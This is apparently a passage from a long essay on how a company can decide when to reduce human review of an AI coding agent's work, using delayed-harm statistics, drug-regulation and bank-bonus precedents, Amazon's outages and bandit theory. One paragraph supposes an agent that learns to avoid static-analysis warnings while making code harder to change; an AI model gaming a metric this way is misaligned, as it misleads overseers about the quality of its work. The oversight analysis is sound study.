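Searching can clear a backlog of hidden bugs. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Claude Mythos Preview had found 271 of them for a single release. Two of the bugs Mozilla describes were 15 and 20 years old.

Such a clear-out distorts the usual statistics. The average lifetime of flaws fixed in 2026 will probably be longer than before because the search found so many old ones, even though it shortened the life of every flaw it found. The chain ladder also stops working, because flaws of all ages surface in the same month. A company that estimates F from 2026 data should therefore separate the flaws that a new search found from those that surfaced by themselves.

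For new code, the lag should shorten if developers search each change for flaws when they merge it, as Mozilla plans to do. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as claiming that defects are finite and that it is becoming possible to find them all. Soon afterwards, Mozilla's engineers wrote more cautiously that they had not yet found them all. If scanning removes the easily found flaws before the merge, most of those that remain will be hard to find. The company would then have fewer flaws but should assume a longer mean lag for them.

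A search also helps the company only if somebody runs it on the company's own code. Schneier and Lie expect such models to do best on software like their training data, such as popular open-source projects, and worse on specialised software that few people have seen. An invoice system written for one company may be closer to the specialised kind.

Attackers can also search for flaws. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for a way to take over a machine remotely and had a working attack the next morning. Given known flaws in one part of Firefox, the model produced 181 working exploits, while the previous model produced two in several hundred attempts. They expect defenders to gain more in the long run but concede that attackers may gain more at first.

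There is already evidence that different searchers find the same flaws. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, counted 18 flaws on Anthropic's list that someone had fixed before Anthropic reported them. If one model can find a flaw easily, other models probably can too, including those that attackers use.

An attacker's discovery of a flaw doesn't necessarily end the evaluation lag. If a stranger quietly downloads invoices for a year, the damage begins earlier but the company recognises it no sooner. The owner therefore can't assume that better attack tools will shorten the lag. A flaw that defenders have found also remains dangerous until they repair it, and by November only about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported were known to be repaired. According to Anthropic's May update, some maintainers had asked it to slow down. A company that audits its own code doesn't depend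 on volunteer maintainers, but it needs to keep engineers free for repairs.

### Early indicators of harm that doesn't exist yet

Scanning can't detect damage that hasn't happened yet. A company can stress-test a trading system for potential losses and run drills without AI to check whether people have lost skills. For other slow harms, such as technical debt, it can look for something measurable now that predicts the later harm.

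*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) gives economists a formal method for predicting a long-term outcome from several early measures. They start with older data that contain both the early measures and the eventual outcome, and estimate the average outcome for each combination of early measures. They then use those estimates to predict outcomes for the treated and untreated groups in a new experiment. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated long-term effect. In a Californian job-training programme, employment in the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

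Suppose that in the company's older product, when the first ten changes to a part of the code take 10% longer than expected, work on that part is 25% slower two years later, and that smaller overruns have proportionally smaller effects. (These numbers are invented.) If changes to the agent's code now take 4% longer than expected, the company would predict a 10% slowdown in two years.

The key assumption is that the agent affects the later outcome only through the early measures. Suppose the agent leaves no record of why the code works as it does. This may not delay the first ten changes, because the engineers still remember the reasons, but it will delay work two years later, when they have left, and the index won't reflect that delay. The link between early and late delays must also be the same in both sets of data, which is doubtful if people, rather than the agent, wrote the older product.

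Medicine has a notorious case of a misleading early indicator. After a heart attack, patients with many irregular extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reported a trial of two of these drugs. The researchers admitted only patients whose extra beats had decreased on a drug, then randomly assigned them to either that drug or a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

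The early indicator had improved in all of these patients, but the drugs could also cause fatal heart rhythms, which a count of extra beats did not reflect. Without the placebo group, doctors could easily have blamed the deaths on the original heart disease. A company that rewards its agent for producing fewer static-analysis warnings could make a similar mistake if the agent learns to avoid the warnings but still makes the code harder to change.

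Comparison groups are useful even when the harm is slow and small. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-term*, studied how Google's users respond to advertising over time. More ads bring in more money today, but people who see too many poor ones learn to ignore them. The researchers showed more ads to one random group of users than to another for several weeks, then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in click rates came from what users had learned during those weeks. The researchers used such experiments to predict long-term effects from short-term measures, and Google halved the number of ads in its mobile search.

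The company could copy this design by randomly choosing some parts of the code to keep under full review while it reduces review elsewhere. After six months, engineers would do similar tasks in both groups, with the same level of review. If the tasks take longer where review was lighter, the difference is probably due to debt that built up in those six months.

The company has to hold back whole parts of the code, not single changes. Technical debt from one change slows down work on nearby code, so if the same part contained both fully and lightly reviewed changes, the debt would slow work in both groups and the comparison would hide it. Few companies have many separate parts to compare. A rule of thumb is that detecting a difference of d standard deviations takes about 16/d² parts in each group. With ten in each, the company can reliably detect only a large harm, of about 1.3 standard deviations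 or more, so finding no difference wouldn't rule out a moderate one.

### Linking each harm to an action and a model

A late harm counts against the agent only if somebody traces it to one of the agent's actions. An audit starts from a particular change, so the auditors already know where each flaw came from. Even if half of the harms that surface by themselves were never traced, auditing 300 changes would raise M from 30 to about 175.

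For harms that come to light in other ways, the company needs provenance logs, which record where each piece of work came from. Trying to reconstruct this afterwards works badly, as Georgia Tech's researchers found when they looked for AI-written flaws among commits that often carried no signature. The company can avoid this by recording the following at the time:

| What to record | What it allows the company to do later |
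|---|---|
| The exact model version and its settings | Calculate M separately for the current model |
| The prompt and standing instructions | Find other changes that may contain the same mistake |
| Who reviewed the change, and how closely | Distinguish a careful acceptance from a reflex |
| Every audit, including clean ones, with the method used | Add the audit to M, and repeat it when a better tool appears |
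| For each repair, the change that caused the fault and the date somebody recognised it | Estimate F from the company's own history |

The model version is easy to overlook, because a supplier may update a model without changing the name customers see. The last row takes the most discipline to fill in, because an engineer who fixes the invoice leak will describe the new permission check but may not look up change 212. For every security repair, the company could require engineers to record which change introduced the flaw, or that nobody could find it. The share of repairs with no identified change would then give a rough idea of how much harm is missing from the record.

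Anthropic's public list of findings is a useful model for such a log. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each entry is based on a document that identifies the code version, the flaw's location and the time of discovery. Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of the document in advance so that outsiders can later check that nobody has altered it. It keeps entries that turn out to be wrong and marks them as withdrawn or duplicate. In November it lowered three of its totals after discovering that many of its reported findings were duplicates.

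The company should treat its verdicts the same way. When somebody traces the leak to change 212, the company should keep the original acceptance and its date in the log, and add the date it recognised the flaw. If an engineer replaces "accepted" with "flawed", the company will know that the change was bad but not how long it took to find out.

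## How fast review may be reduced

An audited log gives the company a value of M for each kind of harm and each model. The owner still has to decide which review to reduce, when, and by how much. A workable rule is to set a tolerable rate for each kind of harm, and to reduce the review that guards against it only when the upper bound on the harm's rate is below the tolerable rate.

### Setting a tolerable rate

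Suppose a security flaw costs the company $20,000 on average, counting the many flaws that nobody ever exploits, and the company could bear $400,000 a year in such losses. (These amounts are invented.) The agent makes 2,000 changes a year, so the tolerable share of flawed changes is

$400,000 / (2,000 × $20,000) = 1%

This rate depends on the volume of work. If the agent starts making 4,000 changes a year, the tolerable rate drops to 0.5%, even if each change is as good as before.

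An average cost is a poor guide when a single event could close the company. If one flaw in 1,000 exposes every customer's records and costs $15 million, it adds only $15,000 to the average cost per flaw, but the company can't pay for it out of $400,000 a year. As with the trading agent, the owner should limit such a loss directly, for example by keeping the records in a system that the agent's code can't read in bulk.

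### What a reviewed record shows about unreviewed work

An engineer read each of the 1,000 changes before it entered the record. If a share p of the agent's proposed changes is flawed and engineers catch a share d of those flaws, the share that gets through is p × (1 − d). The bound of 3/M applies to this smaller share, so the bound for work that nobody reviews is

p ≈ 3 / (M × (1 − d))

The more flaws the engineers catch, the less a clean record shows about what would happen without their review. If they catch 30% of flaws, the company's bound of 5% rises to about 7% without review. If they catch 90%, the bound rises to 50%.

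The flaws that engineers catch in review are also evidence, and they are known without a lag. If a half-hour review costs $60, reviewing pays for itself when it catches at least 3 flaws per 1,000 changes. If engineers caught six, ending review would let about six more through, so the owner should keep it whatever the value of M.

A low count is harder to interpret. If the engineers caught no flaws, either the agent proposes very few or the engineers miss most of them, and the owner can find out which by planting flaws. If d is 5%, the owner has good reason to stop paying for this review, but not to leave the changes unchecked. The $60,000 spent on reviewing 1,000 changes would instead pay for deep two-hour audits of 250 of them.

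### Reducing one kind of review at a time

The owner should decide separately for each kind of harm, because the evidence about them matures at very different speeds:

| Harm | Review that guards against it | What the owner needs before reducing that review |
|---|---|---|
| Broken pages, failed payments | A check that each change works | Enough clean changes that are at least three months old |
| Security flaws | A reading for missing checks and unsafe input | A bound on unreviewed work below the tolerable rate |
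| Technical debt | A periodic look at the whole code base | Later changes to the same code that take no longer than before |
| Trading losses | Approval of each trade | A built-in limit on the loss that the company could survive |
| Lost knowledge and skill | Engineers' own work on the code | Good results in drills without the agent, whatever the agent's record |

The company could reduce the first of these reviews soonest. Its record shows that fewer than 0.6% of changes cause trouble within three months. If the engineers' check caught 80% of such faults, the share without it could be as high as 3%, but automatic tests can take over much of that check. The engineers can then spend their reading time on permissions and input.

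For security, the engineers should read both the changes that obviously concern customers' data and a random sample of the rest, because a flaw can come from several changes that each look harmless.

### A schedule for the security review

If the agent makes r changes a year and the lag is exponential with a mean of L years, the mature exposure after T years is

M = r × [T − L × (1 − e^(−T/L))]

The table uses 2,000 changes a year, a mean lag of four years, and reviewers who catch 30% of flaws. It assumes that nobody has found a flaw in an accepted change.

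| Time in service | M | Bound for reviewed work | Bound for unreviewed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 60 | 5.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 year | 230 | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 18 months | 498 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 2 years | 852 | 0.35% | 0.5% |
| 3 years | 1,779 | 0.17% | 0.24% |

Doubling the time nearly quadruples M, because the record then has twice as many changes and they are twice as old on average. M reaches 1,000 after about 2.2 years. The agent would have had that much evidence after six months under the ordinary rule of three.

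For a tolerable rate of 1%, the company needs an M of 3 / (0.01 × 0.7), or about 430, which it reaches after 17 months. Quadrupling the mean lag from two years to eight roughly doubles the wait, from 12 months to 23. If a flaw's chance of surfacing starts at zero and rises as the flaw ages, a mean lag of four years means waiting about 29 months.

The schedule can continue after one discovered flaw. Replacing 3 with 4.74 raises the required M to about 680, which adds between four and five months. This holds only if the flaw is isolated, so the engineers should first search the other changes for the same mistake.

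When the bound is low enough, the owner can stop the security reading for a random half of the changes and keep it for the rest. The correction for d assumes that the agent's work stays the same when review becomes lighter, but lighter review may affect it. For instance, engineers who no longer read the code may write vaguer requests. The owner can detect this only from the unreviewed changes, which start with an M of zero. An owner who halves the review every three months would make the fourth cut after nine months, when people would have recognised only about 14% of the flaws from the first three months of lighter review.

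The company should tighten review much faster than it loosens it. If someone finds a serious flaw in an unreviewed change, the company can restore full review the same day and have engineers read the earlier unreviewed changes.

### Limiting the number of undiscovered harms

A tolerable rate doesn't limit how many harms are hidden at any one time. If the agent keeps making flawed changes and people recognise them years later, undiscovered flaws accumulate until people find them as fast as the agent adds them. Their number approaches

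changes per year × p × mean lag in years

At p = 1%, this is 2,000 × 0.01 × 4 = 80. After two years, the agent would have made 40 flawed changes. People would have recognised eight or nine of them, and about 31 would still be hidden. Stopping the agent then wouldn't remove the hidden ones, and unless somebody searched for them, 37% would still be hidden four years later.

An agent that works ten times as fast builds up towards 800 hidden flaws. It also reaches its M ten times as fast, but the flaws accumulate before the evidence arrives.

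The owner can use the same formula to limit a trial. Suppose the company wants to leave some changes unreviewed after six months, when the bound is 7.1%, and doesn't want more than 80 hidden flaws from them in the long run. It can leave at most

80 / (0.071 × 4) ≈ 280 changes a year

unreviewed, or about one in seven. The reviewed changes also contain hidden flaws, since the engineers miss 70% of them. Reducing those requires a better review or an audit.

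### How drug regulators decide when to stop waiting

Drug regulators have long had to approve drugs before all their harms could be known. The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline usually called ICH E1, covers drugs that people will take for more than six months for conditions that aren't life-threatening. It recommends testing such a drug on about 1,500 patients in total, including 300 to 600 who take it for six months and 100 who take it for a year. Under the guideline, if none of the 100 has a serious reaction, there is reasonable assurance that the one-year risk is no greater than 3%, which follows from the rule of three.

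Two features of the guideline would suit a rule for agents. First, it sets a separate minimum for the number of patients who have taken the drug for a year, so 1,500 new patients can't make up for having none. The company's record after six months would fail such a test, because none of its changes is a year old. Second, the guideline requires more patients or longer follow-up when there is a specific reason to expect late harm, such as results in animals or experience with related drugs.

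The short periods are based on the belief that most side effects begin within the first few months of treatment. The guideline acknowledges that information on this is incomplete and that the choice of 100 patients is largely a judgement. It also states that trials are not expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000.

Regulators learn much about a drug's safety after they approve it. HealthDay describes a study by Downing and colleagues (2017) of all 222 new drugs and biological products that the American regulator, the FDA, approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 32% of them had at least one safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the FDA's most serious kind) or a safety communication. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. According to MDedge, most of the main trials behind FDA approvals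 have fewer than 1,000 patients and last six months or less.

The 4.2 years don't necessarily contradict the belief about side effects in the guideline. A reaction that strikes one patient in 10,000 within a week of the first dose may still take years to recognise, because a trial of 1,500 patients will probably miss it. A harm can be recognised late because it is slow to appear or because it is rare, and having more users speeds up recognition only of rare harms. In software, a page that fails for one customer in 10,000 will fail sooner if the company gains customers, but engineers who lose a skill over three years won't lose it any sooner.

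Only three of the 123 safety events in the study were withdrawals. In most cases the regulator could respond with a warning and leave the drug on sale, so the figures show a need for monitoring after approval rather than for years of further delay. According to the guideline, Japan could accept as few as 500 patients because it required surveillance after a drug went on sale. An owner could similarly reduce review somewhat earlier in return for regular audits.

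Quick reviews aren't always worse. Pharmacy Times reports that safety events were more frequent among drugs that had accelerated approval or were approved close to the regulator's deadline, but less frequent among drugs reviewed in under 200 days. The quickest reviews may have been for the most straightforward drugs. An owner could similarly approve simple changes quickly, but should be wary of approvals just before a release date.

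Estimates of the delay vary with what counts as a safety problem. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) had a later safety action, and the median time to the first was 2.2 years. But that count includes ordinary new warnings, which Downing and colleagues left out. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older study in which half of all new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction. A company that estimates F from its own log should first decide what counts as harm, because minor problems may surface sooner than serious ones.

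### Why British bankers wait four years for part of their bonus

Bank regulators require banks to hold back part of a bonus so that the bank can reduce it if the banker's decisions turn out badly. In October 2025 British regulators shortened the minimum wait. According to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*, the wait had been up to seven years for higher-paid senior managers, who then had to keep certain awards for a further 6 to 12 months. The Bank of England's *PS21/25* (2025), the policy statement behind the change, sets a single minimum of four years for everyone whose decisions can seriously affect a bank's risk.

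The regulators based this partly on their analysis of recent years, which found that banks discovered 70% of the adverse outcomes of risk-taking within four years of the decision, but less than half within three. One respondent to the consultation had proposed a three-year wait, arguing that most adverse outcomes occur within that time. The figures contradicted this, so an owner has good reason to ask for data when a supplier claims that an agent's mistakes show up quickly.

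Discovery also seems to speed up as bank decisions age. If the lag were exponential and 70% of outcomes surfaced within four years, about 59% would surface within three, but less than half did. If F is instead a curve in which the chance of discovery starts at zero and rises in proportion to age, it gives 49% after three years. There is no particular reason to expect code to follow the same curve, but if it did, 1,000 changes spread over six months would have an M of only about 6. The 70% may be too high if the analysis covered only outcomes that somebody had already discovered.

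At least 30% of adverse outcomes therefore appear after the four years end. The regulators accept this because banks can also reclaim bonuses after paying them, and they expect banks to freeze all unpaid awards to anyone under investigation. They also wanted British banks to be able to compete for staff with banks abroad, so the four-year period is a compromise between that aim and covering the full lag.

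Bonuses can now vest gradually from the start. If a bank releases a deferred bonus in four equal yearly parts, it has paid three quarters by the end of the third year, when less than half of the adverse outcomes have come to light. An owner who cuts review of an agent by a quarter each year would also be moving faster than the evidence arrives and, unlike the bank, could not reclaim anything.

### How Amazon tightened review after its outages

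Amazon moved in the other direction in March 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. According to the Financial Times, an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents over several months, but the reference was gone by the time of a later meeting. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

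The details are disputed. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, relays a report that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. In a statement, Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It says only one incident involved such a tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

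NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems, with two reviews and more documentation for each change. Both this report and Amazon's denial could be true, because such a rule would apply to all changes, not only AI-assisted ones.

Choosing systems by how much damage a failure would cause seems sensible, and it avoids arguments about who or what wrote a change. The 90-day reset suits outages, which show within hours, but it would be far too short to judge security flaws. If flaws take four years on average to surface, only about 6% of those present on the first day would do so before the reset ended. The outages also provide no evidence about late harms, since everyone noticed them immediately.

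### When the developer replaces the model

The 17-month schedule assumes the company uses the same model throughout, but developers now release new models every few months. Suppose the company has used four models in turn, for six months each. After two years, M is 354 for the oldest model's changes, 268 and 170 for those of the next two, and 60 for those of the current model, so most of the evidence concerns models the company no longer uses.

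The strictest response is to reset the record each time the model is replaced. The bound for unreviewed work by the current model is then 7.1%, and it never falls below that if the company keeps changing models every six months. At the other extreme, the company could carry over the whole record and claim a bound of 0.5%, which assumes that the new model makes the same mistakes at the same rate as the old ones.

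A compromise is to carry over part of the record, for example by halving the weight of older evidence at each replacement:

60 + 170/2 + 268/4 + 354/8 ≈ 256

| Treatment of earlier models | M | Bound for unreviewed work |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the record | 60 | 7.1% |
| Halve the weight at each replacement | 256 | 1.7% |
| Halve the weight and audit 370 of the current model's changes | 430 | 1.0% |
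| Carry over everything | 852 | 0.5% |

The third row assumes that the audit finds half of all flaws and that its result is clean. Under those assumptions, the company can meet the 1% target for a model that has been in use for only six months, and doing so takes about 740 hours.

The factor of one half is arbitrary, but the company can look for evidence to adjust it. It can give the new model a random set of old tasks from the log, along with the tasks in which earlier models introduced flaws, and have the same auditors examine the old and new solutions. If the new model makes similar mistakes at a similar rate, a higher weight is reasonable. If its mistakes are different, the old record is of little use even if the new model makes fewer mistakes, because the company doesn't know how long the new kinds of flaw stay hidden.

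Problems found in an earlier model should count fully against its successor. Under the drug guideline, signs of late harm from a related drug are a reason to ask for more evidence about the new one. If an earlier model repeatedly left out permission checks, the company should assume that its successor does too until an audit shows otherwise.

Some of what the company has learned depends much less on the model, or not at all. The share of flaws that reviewers catch depends partly on the reviewers, and the lag depends heavily on how many people use the product and how hard anyone looks for flaws. The company can keep these estimates and adjust them if the new model's flaws turn out to be harder to spot.

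The company could also keep the old model for unreviewed work and use the new one only under review. The old model's record would then continue to mature. But the company would forgo any improvement in the meantime, and the supplier may withdraw the old model before its record is useful.

### What delayed feedback costs in theory

Computer scientists study a simplified version of the owner's problem called the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines with unknown odds. In each round a learner chooses one of several options, such as full or light review, and later finds out the result. The learner's regret is how much worse it does in total than if it had always chosen the best option.

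Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) showed in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* that the effect of delay depends on whether the odds stay the same. If they do, the delay adds a roughly fixed amount to the regret. This amount depends on the number of outstanding results, which on average is at most the mean delay counted in rounds. The company makes 8,000 changes in four years. If the worse option causes one extra flawed change in 100, the delay adds about 80 flaws in total, however long the company keeps using the agent.

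If the odds can change unpredictably, the delay multiplies the regret instead. Joulani and colleagues' method for this case runs many copies of an ordinary learner, and each copy waits for the result of its last choice before making another. With 8,000 results outstanding there are 8,001 copies, and each learns from a tiny share of the data. If the guaranteed limit on regret without delay grows with the square root of the number of rounds, the delay makes that limit about 89 times as large (√8,001). *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) likewise reports that the extra regret from delay grows with the number of rounds when the odds are unpredictable, but not when they are stable.

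The company's situation is somewhere between these cases. One model's flaw rate on similar tasks may be fairly stable, but a new model or a new attack technique can change it. Replacing models frequently therefore wastes some of the effort the company puts into learning about each one.

Both results also assume that good and bad outcomes take equally long to arrive. With code, the benefit of a change is visible at once and its harm appears later. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) studies this harder case, where early outcomes are biased and can make the worse option look better. The loss from choosing worse options then depends on how long nearly all of the outcomes take to arrive, rather than about half of them, as it does when good and bad outcomes are equally delayed.

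The reason is that the missing results could all be bad. If two options' flaw rates differ by one percentage point and 2% of the results are missing, those results could reverse the ranking. For this difference, the formula in Lancewicki and colleagues uses the time by which 99.75% of results have arrived. If every result had an exponential delay with a mean of four years, half would arrive within 2.8 years, but 99.75% would take 24. This is a worst-case guarantee, so the company doesn't necessarily have to wait 24 years. An owner who knows roughly what F looks like can correct for the bias and decide much sooner.

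Some harms never lead to a report. *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (Han, 2026) allows for infinite delays and for reports that don't identify the round they came from, like a leak that nobody traces to a change. In the worst case, if the missing share can be as large as the difference between two options, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Waiting longer then doesn't help, so the company has to trace more harms or look for them itself.

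The theory also suggests how to try out lighter review. One standard method always picks the option that currently looks best. If results arrive after a fixed delay, this method can keep choosing a bad option for the whole delay, then do the same with the next one. Another method divides the rounds equally among the options and drops one only when it is clearly worse. Lancewicki and colleagues show that the delay can add to the first method's losses once for each option, but adds to the second method's losses only about once in total. This supports keeping a random half of the changes under full review, instead of moving all of them to light review as soon as the record looks good.

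### When the rule seems too strict

For some harms, the rule may never allow the owner to reduce review. With a tolerable rate of 0.1%, the company needs an M of about 4,300, which takes five years with the same model. No current model is likely to stay in use that long. The owner then has to change something else, such as how much damage a mistake can do. For example, every page could be required to request invoices through one central function that checks who is asking. A missing check on a single page would then do no damage, so the company could tolerate a higher rate of such mistakes. The central function would still need careful review, but it is a small piece of code that rarely changes.

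People's work has late harms too. The four-year lag comes from flaws in human-written code, which many companies accept after one colleague has glanced at it. If the company's engineers have a flaw rate of 1% and the owner accepts that, asking the agent for 0.1% would be a double standard. But the comparison should allow for volume and repeated mistakes. An engineer who makes 200 changes a year with a 1% flaw rate builds up towards eight hidden flaws, while the agent builds up towards 80. Ten engineers would also reach 80, but they would be less likely than one model to make the same mistake in every project.

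Waiting is also expensive. At $60 a change, 17 months of security review cost the company about $166,000. In that time, the review prevents about $830,000 of losses if the agent's true flaw rate is 5%, but only about $17,000 if it is 0.1%. The record can't distinguish these two rates after six months, but the count of caught flaws can if reviewers really catch 30%. In the first 1,000 changes, they should have caught about 15 flaws at the 5% rate and probably none at the 0.1% rate. An owner who has measured d and sees no catches can reasonably shift most of the money to audits well before the 17 months are over.

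Reversible actions usually need less review, because undoing a mistake quickly limits the harm. A misplaced button might cost $20 to fix, so such changes can go unreviewed before M matures. But somebody has to notice the mistake while undoing it still helps, which is unlikely with a leak like the one from change 212 or with 150 copies of a discount rule.
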